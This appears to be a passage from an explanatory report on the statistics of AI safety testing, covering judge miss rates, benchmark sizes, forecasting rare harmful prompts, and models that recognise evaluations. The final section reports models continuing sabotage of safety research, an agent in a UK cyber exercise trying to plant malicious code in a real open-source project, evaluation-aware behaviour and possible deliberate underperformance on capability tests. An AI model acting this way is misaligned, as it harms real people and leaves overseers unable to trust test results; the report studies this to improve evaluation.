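A low error rate also doesn't ensure that a judge catches rare failures. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but it misses every harmful answer. A limit on the miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the judge approves, is more useful for safety testing because a tester can use it to adjust a failure-rate bound for the failures the judge missed. This adjustment assumes that harmful answers in the test resemble those used to certify the judge.

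### What a clean benchmark can show

Kaur calculates how large a benchmark of fixed prompts must be to support different claims about a model's harm rate. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has only a 5% chance of answering 299 prompts without a harmful answer. Many public benchmarks are at least that large. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the harm rate is 0.1%, reaching the same 5% chance takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

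Telling two low rates apart takes even more prompts. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 prompts with no harmful response, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%, because a model with either rate would probably produce that result.

For still rarer harms, even a very large benchmark is too small. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an example of the most a tester could run. If none of them produces the harm, the odds favoring a given harm rate over one half as high fall by at least half only when the higher rate is above 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

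A single harmful answer can be weaker evidence of danger than it appears. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate would give two or three. Exactly one harmful answer is about seven times as likely at the lower rate.

All these figures concern sample size, the first of Kaur's three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment. They do not establish the other two, that the prompts represent deployment and that good results carry over to prompts outside the benchmark. They also depend on the prompts being independent, but benchmark authors often write many variations of one template. If a benchmark has 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, a standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide roughly as much evidence as 880 independent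 ones.

To examine the second condition, Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user prompts. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user prompts. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, though their creators meant them to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Expert red-teamers resemble real attackers more closely because they adapt to the model's answers, but a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last reply, count as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. To interpret a failed attack, the tester also needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never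 report this success rate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A pass-or-fail result discards information that could help predict rare failures. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass a single test, but it is more dangerous than one that never fails. Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer, and use the highest values to forecast that of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

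Let $E(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\ln E(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants fitted to the ten most dangerous test prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima of large samples, gives reasons to expect this pattern for many distributions, but not for all.

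For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 6 in a million for the one-in-100 prompt and 3 in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 prompt. The logarithm then shrinks by a third, from 12 to 8, with this tenfold increase in $n$. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is 0.5% for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 2.9% for the one-in-100,000 prompt. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably find no failures, yet a larger deployment is forecast to include a much more dangerous prompt.

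Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some errors were very large, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts.

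Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general, because the model can compute this without generating many samples. An attacker might get the same information in other words.

The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Even when these assumptions hold, extrapolation can fail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer, and all other prompts are nearly harmless. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase about 90% of the time, and its ten highest values then contain no evidence of it. In a deployment with 100,000 prompts, about ten would contain the phrase. The forecast can estimate the risk of much rarer failures than a Clopper–Pearson bound can, but only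 because it assumes that the most dangerous prompts continue the pattern seen in the sample.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can recognise tests, whether it is being tested becomes a feature of the input, which by definition differs between testing and deployment. Suppose a model always behaves safely when a prompt looks like a test. If 90% of test prompts look like tests and no deployment prompts do, realistic prompts are ten times as common in deployment. At best, 3,000 tests without a failure then support a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%, because only the 300 realistic prompts could have revealed unsafe behaviour. If the model recognises every test, the density ratio is infinite and no number of tests gives a bound. This is the extreme case of Srivastava's lower bounds, where the triggers are present in every deployment prompt but absent from testing.

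A newer model may fail fewer tests because it behaves better or because it more often recognises that it is being tested, and pass-or-fail results do not show which. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, faces this problem in its tests for sabotage of safety research. In one test, AISI placed models partway through a sabotage attempt to see whether they would continue it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises interpreting these results cautiously because models increasingly recognise evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

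Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity exercises in which AI agents had to find a hidden piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately ran them with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, some directed at real people and organisations. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs.

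In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise. If a model behaves worse when it believes nothing is at stake, mistaking real situations for tests can cause failures in deployment too.

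However, mistaken belief may not explain the attack. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate therefore doesn't show how much less often they would attack in real use.

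Anthropic faces the same uncertainty in assessing its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

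Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited avoids part of the problem with input distributions, since a model that cannot carry out an attack will not do so on any prompt. But developers also measure capabilities with tests, and a model that recognises those tests could deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.
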